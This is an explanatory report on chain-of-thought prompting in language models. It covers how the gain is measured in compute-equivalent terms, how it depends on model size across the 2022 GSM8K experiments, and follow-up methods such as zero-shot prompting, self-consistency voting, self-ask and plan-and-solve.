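# Chain-of-thought prompting: how much training compute it is worth, and how that depends on model scale

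## Chain-of-thought prompting and how its gain is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting uses only the prompt to get a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and the prompt is the text it has to continue. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and the example on the paper's first page shows most of how it works.

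A model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 to make lunch and buying 6 more. In one version of the test, the prompt opens with a solved problem about tennis balls, and the solution states only that the answer is 11. The model copies that format and answers 27, which is wrong. In the other version, the solution also shows the working: there are five balls to start with, two cans of three make six, and five and six make eleven. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

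The model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does with any given text, were the same in both runs. The only differences were some extra words in the prompt and, as a result, some extra words in the output. The extra output matters because a language model writes a small piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next piece. Once the model has written the 3, it only has to add 6 to it, whereas when it answers directly, it has to get from the question to the answer without writing down any intermediate steps.

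The steps help only when they come before the answer. Wei and colleagues also tried prompts in which the working followed the answer, and the models did about as well as with no working. In another variant, the models wrote a row of dots the length of the equation needed to solve the problem, and that didn't help either. The gain therefore probably comes from the content of the steps rather than the extra length. The method also took little work to set up. Earlier researchers had trained models on large collections of worked solutions, which people first had to write. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic tests.

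### Terms

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. A model's size is the number of its parameters, or weights. The models in the 2022 experiments ranged from about 350 million parameters (the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3) to 540 billion (the largest version of Google's PaLM).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate it with a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text. By this rule, training a model with 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP. If two models of the same family are trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their training compute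 is the ratio of their parameter counts.

Inference compute is the compute that a trained model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training compute, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it raises inference compute by up to ten times, because the worked solutions in the 2022 prompts were up to ten times as long as the answers alone.

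A base model has learned only to continue text, so it won't necessarily answer a question. Wang and Zhou (2024) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* that without a format such as "Q:" and "A:", it continues writing the question. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further on requests and suitable responses. Few-shot examples are solved problems placed in the prompt before the real one, like the tennis ball problem above. A prompt without any examples is called zero-shot.

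A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. The most common benchmark in this literature is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the one about the apples.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Accuracy gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues ask how ten more points on a difficult mathematics benchmark compare with ten more points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or with a 10% drop in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). There is no obvious way to convert one of these gains into another. Some benchmarks are also easier to improve on than others, and a technique tested on one of those will look impressive whatever its merits.

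Their solution is to convert every improvement into training compute. More training compute raises scores on a great many tasks, fairly predictably, so one can ask how much of it would have bought the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the technique. Call the score p.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C, now with the technique. Call it p*.
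3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a plain model, without the technique, would score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

As a made-up example, suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP gets 40% of a benchmark's questions right when it answers directly and 55% when it writes out steps. If a model of the same family would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 55% when answering directly, then chain-of-thought prompting has a gain of 5 on that benchmark, because it raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. A gain of 1 means the technique did not change the score, and a gain below 1 means the technique lowered the score.

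Converting gains from points to training compute is useful because the same gain in points can be worth different amounts of compute on different benchmarks. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, the research institute Epoch AI reports that, above 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times more training compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the same increase goes with about 17 points, though the trend is much noisier. A technique that adds 12 points on each benchmark is therefore worth about ten times more compute on GPQA Diamond, but only about five times more (10 to the power 12/17) on MATH Level 5.

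The definition requires the plain models to come from one family, since the relation between compute and scores varies from family to family. Their developers must also have trained them efficiently, so that C is the least compute that gets a score of p. The result applies only to the benchmark used. A gain of 5 on word problems doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, which would have improved the model at many other things too. Hardly anyone trains a model at C′ to check, so published figures mostly come from comparing existing models or extending a fitted curve.

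One can also define the gain in reverse, as how much training compute the technique saves if the score stays the same. This ambiguity is less obvious, but it matters for chain of thought in particular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in how developers train models, defines the gain this way, as a function f(C). Training by the new method with compute C/f(C) matches training by the old method with compute C. The two definitions agree only if the technique multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

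The gain can also be measured in reverse, by finding the least training compute a model needs to reach the plain score of 40% when it writes steps. In the invented example, if the technique works equally well at every model size, the model needs a fifth of the compute, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain is again 5. If smaller models benefit less from writing steps, it might need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain would be only 2, even though the technique is the same. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models much more than small ones, so a compute-equivalent gain for it means little unless the model's size is also reported.

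### Three different gains

A ratio of this kind needs a baseline, and chain of thought has several possible ones. Papers tend to call the gain over any of them "the benefit of chain of thought". The literature has no settled names for the separate comparisons, so the following names are new to this report.

The *prompting gain* is a model's score when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, minus its score when it answers in its default way, with or without steps. The *written-reasoning gain* is its score when it writes steps, minus its score when it must answer directly. Both compare scores from the same weights. The *reasoning-training gain* is the score of a model trained to produce long chains of thought, minus the score of the same model without that training, so it compares two sets of weights.

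In 2022 the prompting gain and the written-reasoning gain were nearly the same. That year's experiments steered the baseline model towards answering directly. In the few-shot tests, the baseline's examples showed only answers, and the model imitated them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step", which took an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Their baseline prompt ended in words such as "The answer is", so that the model would write the answer next. Those 30 points are therefore, strictly, a written-reasoning gain. Readers took them as the prompting gain, but the difference hardly mattered for the base models of the time, which usually answered directly unless shown otherwise.

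Wang and Zhou studied that habit. A model normally writes the token it rates most probable at each step. With this method, the base version of PaLM-2 Large, a later Google model, scored 34.8% on GSM8K and typically gave an answer with no working. One question was about the total price of 16 glasses that cost 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model's default answer was 60 dollars. Wang and Zhou then had the model start its answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continue normally. One of the less probable tokens led to a worked calculation and the right answer, 64 dollars.

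To choose among the ten attempts, they measured the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the runner-up's probability from the top candidate's, then averaged the differences. In the glasses problem, the average was 0.994 for the attempt that showed its working and 0.029 for the default attempt. Picking the attempt with the highest confidence each time raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, without any request for steps in the prompt.

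This is decent evidence that the base model could already produce the steps, at least on problems of this kind, but didn't do so by default. Wang and Zhou suspect this is because training text contains mostly easy questions, which people answer directly. A step-by-step instruction still worked better, raising the same model's score to 75.1%, a prompting gain of about 40 points. On artificial puzzles that take three or more steps, correct working was much harder to find among the alternatives, and there the model also seems to learn something from the worked examples in a prompt.

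Developers later added many step-by-step solutions to instruction-tuning data, and models began writing out steps by default. The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K, while the base model scored 34.8% by default. Some of that difference may come from other effects of the tuning, but a model that already writes out steps has much less to gain from being prompted to.

By April 2023, ChatGPT was writing out steps for arithmetic problems without being told to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that the step-by-step instruction no longer helped it on those problems, although it still helped on some other reasoning tasks. The steps themselves may still have mattered for arithmetic, because a model that writes them by default can gain little from being asked for them. For example, a model might score 85% by default,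 86% when the prompt asks for steps, and 50% when it must answer directly (these numbers are also invented). Its prompting gain would be 1 point and its written-reasoning gain would be 36. Only a test that forbids the steps can distinguish this model from one that doesn't need them.

The reasoning-training gain came last, with reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI trained o1 further on examples of written reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve its chains of thought. The compute-equivalent gain can be defined fairly easily here too, as how much more training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's scores. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better training, because o1 also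 writes much more than GPT-4o, so some of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

Three questions remain. At what model size does writing out steps begin to help, and is that threshold fixed? How much training compute is the gain worth, on which tasks, and against which baseline? When models reason by default, does writing out steps help less, or does only the gain from asking for them disappear?

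## 2022: Written steps help only the largest models

Researchers had models write out intermediate steps before anyone showed that a prompt was enough to produce them. A model that answers directly has a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was part of the reason large models were bad at adding long numbers and predicting the output of computer programs. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", a stretch of text before the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad contains the usual school method: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86.

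The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, and the training sums had up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models could add with the scratchpad, but models trained only on sums and answers could not add even at 1 billion parameters. To test whether the scratchpad helped only by putting more information into the training text, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use it and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models trained without a scratchpad, which suggests that the benefit came from writing the steps while answering.

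The method also helped a model with 137 billion parameters that had not been trained to use it. The model was given four solved examples in its prompt and asked to evaluate polynomials. It got 8.8% right when the examples showed only answers, and 20.1% when they showed the value of each term. This was chain-of-thought prompting under another name, though only for calculations with a fixed procedure that someone could write down in advance.

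### The prompts, models and tasks

Wei and colleagues applied the idea to questions in ordinary language and dropped the training. For most of the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained the eight solved problems mentioned earlier, with or without their working. None of the eight takes more than two steps, so longer problems required a longer solution than any in the prompt.

The first version of the paper, in January 2022, covered only LaMDA, a family of Google models built for dialogue, in five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Later versions added:

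- PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters
- GPT-3 in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion
- UL2, a Google model with 20 billion
- Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, for which the paper gives no size

The GPT-3 sizes are presumed, because OpenAI offered the models under product names. The models were probably also instruction-tuned, which makes them harder to compare with PaLM models of similar size.

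The arithmetic tests were GSM8K, three other sets of word problems (SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS), and AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra questions. The commonsense tests included everyday multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, calculations with dates, judgements about sports, and plans for a household robot. Two artificial tasks tested how well the model handled symbols. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. All the tests scored only the final answer.

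### Accuracy by model size

These are the scores on GSM8K for most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
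| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

All seven tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, including four that the table leaves out, did worse when they wrote steps. Some of these drops are small enough to be chance. The smallest PaLM lost 0.8 points, for example, which is about ten of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. But chance is unlikely to explain drops in all seven models, and even if the true effect in them were zero, it would be far below the 39 points that the largest PaLM gained.

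Without written steps, increasing model size improved scores only a little. The largest PaLM has almost nine times as many parameters as the middle one, but scored only 8.3 points higher when both answered directly. Written steps raised the middle model's score by 20.3 points, putting it well above the largest model's direct-answering score. Comparisons like this were later used to estimate how much training compute written steps are worth.

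The largest PaLM also beat the previous GSM8K record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. PaLM scored 56.9%, or 58.6% when a calculator program redid the arithmetic in the steps. Google's announcement of the result, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022), gave the score as 58%. People were impressed that eight examples in a prompt had matched a system built for the task.

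The paper's descriptions of the size threshold don't quite agree. According to the main text, the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters, while an appendix reports that it harms most models below 10 billion. The scores fit the appendix better, since PaLM gained 20 points on GSM8K at 62 billion parameters. Even the smallest PaLM improved by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the four other arithmetic tests, whereas the LaMDA and GPT-3 models of about the same size got worse on all five tests.

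Parameter count is also only a rough guide when comparing model families. The 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model gained 2.5 points on GSM8K, while a slightly smaller PaLM model gained eight times as much. Written steps could therefore help one model but not another of the same size, which a threshold stated only in parameters would miss.

### Where the pattern differs

The method became famous for its results on GSM8K, one of the hardest tests in the set. The three PaLM models behaved quite differently on other tasks. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with direct answering, then with written steps. The two arithmetic tasks are subsets of MAWPS, and the letter scores with written steps are rounded down.

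| Task | PaLM 8 billion | PaLM 62 billion | PaLM 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | 41.8 → 46.6 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 4.2 → 15.8 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 42.2 → 94.7 |
| Sports judgements | 55.1 → 75.2 | 72.1 → 93.6 | 80.5 → 95.4 |
| Last letters of two words | 2.6 → 18 | 6.8 → 85 | 7.6 → 99 |

In the sports task, the model has to decide whether a sentence such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible. A typical chain of thought states that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship belongs to American football, then answers no. The smallest PaLM gained 20 points on this task, as much as the 62-billion-parameter model gained on GSM8K. The largest gained the least, partly because it was already at 80.5% and had less room to improve. But the results show no sign of a threshold at or above 8 billion parameters.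 The task needs two facts and one comparison, which apparently even the smallest model could often manage.

When models had to join the last letters of names, direct answering scored below 8% at every size, while written steps brought the largest model close to a perfect score. This task seems even easier, because the worked examples show the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. Written steps already added 16 points in the smallest PaLM, so the threshold for this task may also be below 8 billion parameters.

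Wei and colleagues kept the two-word examples in the prompt but asked for the last letters of three-word names. The smallest PaLM model got none right, while the middle one scored 59.6% and the largest 94.8%. With four-word names, the scores were 0.2%, 13.4% and 63.0%. The model size needed to do well on the same task with the same prompt therefore depends on how many steps the answer takes, which makes it doubtful that there is a single size threshold.

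Writing steps also lowered some large models' scores. On the everyday multiple-choice questions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%, and Codex fell by more than four points. The largest LaMDA lost about five points on the algebra questions. According to the paper, written steps can be expected to help a lot when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and making the model larger has done little for direct answers. One-step arithmetic doesn't meet these conditions, since a model that gets 94% right directly has little to gain.

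### What the models wrote

Wei and colleagues read many of the outputs to see where the steps went wrong. The small models wrote fluent sentences that didn't follow from one another. They were weak at arithmetic, and they often got the letter task wrong even though the prompt showed them exactly what to do. They also often gave no usable answer, because they repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion.

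That last failure probably explains some of the strangest scores. On the yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3 got 20.6% right when answering directly and 0.9% when writing steps. A model that said yes or no at random would get about half right, so nearly all the outputs with steps must have lacked a valid answer. Writing steps therefore hurts small models through both bad reasoning and failure to finish, and accuracy alone can't separate the two.

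LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, was the first of the larger models whose working the researchers examined closely. They took 50 GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly and found that the working was also correct in 48 or 49 of them (the paper gives both figures). They don't claim that this holds for every kind of task. A model is unlikely to reach the right number in a word problem by chance, but it can easily pick the right option out of two or five for a bad reason.

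They also read 50 wrong solutions. In 8% the only mistake was in a calculation, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise good argument, and in 22% it had left out one step. The remaining 54% had bigger errors, mostly a misunderstanding of the question. One question involved 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones. The model subtracted 30 from 110 and answered that there were 80 silver coins.

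The researchers then sorted 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what a larger model does better. They counted 20 misunderstandings, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors, and checked which of these problems the 540-billion-parameter PaLM got right. In one problem, somebody cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger model converted the wire's length to 48 inches, divided by 6, and answered 8. In another, four schools each send two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. The smaller model counted the 40 players correctly but added four coaches instead of eight.

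The larger model fixed a substantial share of the errors in every category, so the improvement wasn't confined to one kind of mistake, such as arithmetic slips. The number of fixes is less informative, because the researchers had selected problems that the smaller model got wrong, and a model with a much higher score was bound to solve many of them. The GSM8K scores alone imply that the larger model solved at least 38% of the problems that the smaller one missed. Wei and colleagues concluded that success with written steps probably depends on several abilities that improve with size, but they called their analysis preliminary.

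### Which part of the method does the work

Written steps change several things at once. They produce an equation, they give the model more tokens in which to compute, and they fill the prompt with relevant material. Wei and colleagues tested these separately by changing what the solved examples contained. An experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method like this is called an ablation. These are the results for the 137-billion LaMDA, in percent:

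| Content of the solved examples | GSM8K | ASDiv (easier word problems) | Last letters of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | not tested |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 38.6 | 0.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 77.5 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the sentences between the numbers matter. On ASDiv they hardly do, since the equation alone gave 5.8 points of the 6.5-point gain. On GSM8K the equation alone didn't help. In one GSM8K question, a ping pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points, and then got the sum wrong as well. With full sentences, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and that the total is 9. So the gain on GSM8K can't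 come just from writing a formula, and the sentences helped the model work out which formula to write.

Writing a row of dots gave no improvement, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. This result is fairly narrow because the row was shorter than a full chain of thought and nobody had trained the model to use dots. A model trained differently might compute something useful while writing them.

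When the worked solutions in the prompt gave the answer before the steps, they didn't help on GSM8K, and the score on the letter task fell to zero. This suggests that the solutions don't help simply by activating the model's knowledge of arithmetic, because then the order wouldn't matter.

The wording of the steps also affected accuracy, but less than their position did. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the eight problems, and the first writer added a terser set. With these prompts, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored between 11.1% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for direct answering. Solutions by crowd workers, taken from the GSM8K training set, gave about 12.6%. So the method didn't depend on one person's style, but the best prompt's gain (11.1 points) was more than twice the worst's (4.6 points). On the coin task, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%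 depending on the writer. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved it perfectly.

### An "emergent ability of model scale"

Wei and colleagues summed up the effect of model size by calling chain-of-thought prompting an "emergent ability of model scale". The term comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey that many of the same researchers published that summer. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They count a technique as emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

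By that definition, they put the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems at 68 billion parameters, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, based on LaMDA. For the version without examples, "Let's think step by step", they list 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, based on GPT-3. In the same table, the scratchpad helps with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less compute than for word problems. The difference isn't surprising, because addition is a much narrower task and the scratchpad models had trained on it specifically. Still, it suggests that a threshold of around 100 billion parameters is specific to a particular combination of models, prompts and tasks.

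There were also too few models to locate the threshold precisely. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight or nine times larger than the one before. GPT-3 jumped from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 26. Writing steps lowered the 6.7-billion model's score on GSM8K and tripled the 175-billion model's, so the crossover could be anywhere between those sizes. With only those two measurements, a gradual improvement would look sudden.

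The models of the time had also trained on little text for their size. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the compute figures in the survey imply about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), 5 for LaMDA (68 billion) and 13 for PaLM (62 billion). The same calculation gives about 17 for Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022 to make better use of training compute. Training on more text per parameter may partly explain why PaLM gained so much more than LaMDA at nearly the same size, but Google had also changed the training data and the architecture, and nobody tested the causes separately.

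Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that developers probably weren't training models optimally yet, that better data or methods could bring an ability to smaller models, and that they weren't claiming any particular scale was necessary. They pointed to 14 other tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. So even some of the people who had claimed that only huge models benefit from written steps considered the claim provisional, and smaller models did come to benefit within a couple of years.

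The scoring is another reason for caution. A word problem counts as solved only if the final number is right, which usually requires every step to be right. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. As that chance rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of solved problems rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Equal improvements in the skill therefore raise the score by 14 points and then by 42. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that measuring only a few points on such a curve makes the rise look even more sudden. The error analysis of LaMDA suggests that this is a real concern, since 46% of the wrong solutions were nearly right but received no credit.

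Researchers still disagree about how much of emergence this explains. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, because measures based on the probability of each token improve smoothly with scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) counters that a good measure has to capture whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and that some jumps remain with such measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a proposal to define the threshold by how well a model predicts text instead of by its size.

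## 2022 to 2023: Shorter prompts, more samples and search

By May 2023, researchers had published several methods that built on chain-of-thought prompting. Some changed the wording of the prompt, and others had the model write many chains of thought instead of one. The experiments show how much these methods improved models' performance without changing their weights, and how much compute each answer took. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the scores don't settle whether such prompts still help.

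### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples only help much if they suit the task. Kojima and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on MultiArith, the multi-step word problems in MAWPS. It scored 88.2% with worked arithmetic examples, but only 27.0% when the worked examples came from everyday multiple-choice questions. With no examples, it scored 17.7% when answering directly and 78.7% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

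The method runs the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the instruction, and the model continues with a chain of thought.
2. The second prompt repeats all of that text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program reads off the number.

The second run is short, and the model no longer processes eight worked solutions before each question. Generating the chain of thought probably still accounts for most of the extra inference compute.

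Kojima and colleagues compared 16 prompt sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and the weakest sentence that encouraged reasoning gave 45.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, about the same as direct answering. So adding an arbitrary sentence doesn't help, but scores can differ by 20 points or more between sentences with nearly the same meaning. On GSM8K, the same model still did better with eight good worked examples (48.7%) than with the instruction (40.7%).

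Some of the reported gains depend on how the second prompt asks for the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. The gain disappeared when the second prompt was a plain "The answer is", with 54.3% accuracy for direct answers and 52.3% for answers with written steps. The 12.7% is far below chance, probably because many answers were in the wrong format. The arithmetic gains barely changed with the wording.

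The instruction also lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model's reasoning steps were often sensible, but it tended to name several options when it couldn't narrow them down to one.

Model size affected the results much as it had with worked examples. Kojima and colleagues tried 17 models with between 0.3 billion and 540 billion parameters. On arithmetic, direct answering improved slowly or not at all with size. With the instruction to think step by step, scores rose steeply in the larger GPT-3 and PaLM models, while the small models gained nothing.

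Two of the other tasks they used came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests. On one, which involves working out a date from a description, the instruction raised accuracy from 49.3% to 67.5%. This task also belongs to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and colleagues selected in 2022. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of the BIG-Bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the harder set kept only tasks on which no reported model had done so, and that models including GPT-3 and PaLM fell short of the average rater when they answered directly. The tasks range from recommending films to multi-step arithmetic, and *Chain of Code* (2023) notes that the set comes with chain-of-thought prompts, which makes it convenient for comparing written steps with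 direct answering. But the selection favours written steps, because it left out the tasks that models could already do without them. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, also points out that most of the problems need only a few steps and that some have shortcuts. For example, in a task that asks which shape a list of drawing commands produces, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands.

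### Voting over many chains of thought

In early chain-of-thought experiments, the model always picked the most probable token, which produced a single chain per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model pick tokens partly at random, so it wrote a different chain each time. They collected 40 chains per question, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer.

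One question was how far apart two stops were on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first came after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. In its default chain, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one of the random chains, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. The method relies on there often being several correct routes to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different numbers.

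Voting can find the right answer even when most chains are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any other. In an invented example, 40% of a model's chains end in the right answer, 20% end in one particular wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other numbers. Of 40 chains, about 16 give the right answer and about 8 give the most common wrong one. A single random chain is right 40% of the time, but the vote is right about 95% of the time.

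The second problem is the one about 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones. The right answer is 40 silver coins, and the tempting wrong answer is 80. Suppose that 30% of the chains reach 40, 45% reach 80, and the rest are scattered. Then about 12 chains vote for 40 and 18 for 80, so 80 usually wins. The vote is right only about 13% of the time, compared with 30% for a single random chain, and adding more chains lowers its accuracy further.

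Voting selects a model's most common answer more reliably than sampling a single chain does, but it doesn't check the reasoning. With enough chains, the model's score on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which its most common answer is correct.

These are the GSM8K results, in percent. The scores for one chain differ by up to three points from those Wei and colleagues reported for the same models.

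| Model | One chain | Vote over 40 chains | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 7.3 | +3.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | +10.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | +17.9 |
| Codex, size not given | 60.1 | 78.0 | +17.9 |

Stronger models gained more points, and the pattern was similar within the LaMDA family. This makes sense, since voting can't help on a problem where the model hardly ever finds the right answer. UL2 scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, whether it sampled one chain or 40. The trend reverses when the stronger model has little left to gain. On easy addition and subtraction problems, PaLM gained 1.8 points from voting and LaMDA gained 10.6.

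Voting also worked without examples in the prompt. With "Let's think step by step", PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K from one chain and 69.2% from a vote over 40 chains. The voted score is well above PaLM's score with eight worked examples and one chain.

Voting even helped on some tasks where writing out steps had lowered accuracy. On one such task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with one chain of thought, and 88.4% with a vote. The comparison isn't quite fair, because direct answering got only one attempt.

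Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model gave it. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM scored 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because it gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement between the chains was a better guide, since answers with more votes were more often correct. But chains can also agree on a wrong answer, as in the coin problem.

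Sampling forty chains uses roughly 40 times as much inference compute as sampling one. If one chain already uses ten times as much as a direct answer, forty use about 400 times as much. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten chains, so a user could get most of it with much less compute.

### Follow-up questions and plans

Other researchers kept to a single chain and tried to structure it better. Self-ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write follow-up questions and answer them before giving its final answer. To find when the author of *Frankenstein* was born, for example, the model would first write "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and answer "Mary Shelley", then write "When was Mary Shelley born?" and answer "1797".

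Press and colleagues had found that GPT-3 models often failed at such questions even when they knew both facts. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it using two functions, f, which maps a book to its author, and g, which maps an author to a birth year. The gap is the share of examples in which a model gets both f(x) and g(f(x)) right when asked for each step separately, but gets g(f(x)) wrong when asked for it directly from x. The 2025 experiments also found the gap in newer models, including some in the Llama 3 family.

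Since the gap covers only questions whose parts the model can already answer, a larger model's extra knowledge wouldn't close it by itself. Writing down the intermediate answer turns the problem into two questions that the model can handle. Davidson and colleagues report that self-ask did better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on these questions. Self-ask still needs only one chain, so it should use a similar amount of inference compute.

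In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the errors that remain when a model is prompted with "Let's think step by step". In 100 arithmetic problems, they found 7 calculation errors, 12 missing steps and 27 misunderstandings. Their prompt instead begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then asks the model to carry out the plan. A more detailed version also asks it to list the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

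They tested this on text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3. Across six sets of arithmetic problems, the average score was 70.4% with the old instruction, 72.9% with a plan, and 76.7% with the detailed version. Eight worked examples gave 77.6%, so a better instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost by leaving out the examples. On GSM8K, the detailed version gained only 2.9 points. Its instructions mainly target missing steps and calculation errors, but most of the mistakes were misunderstandings.

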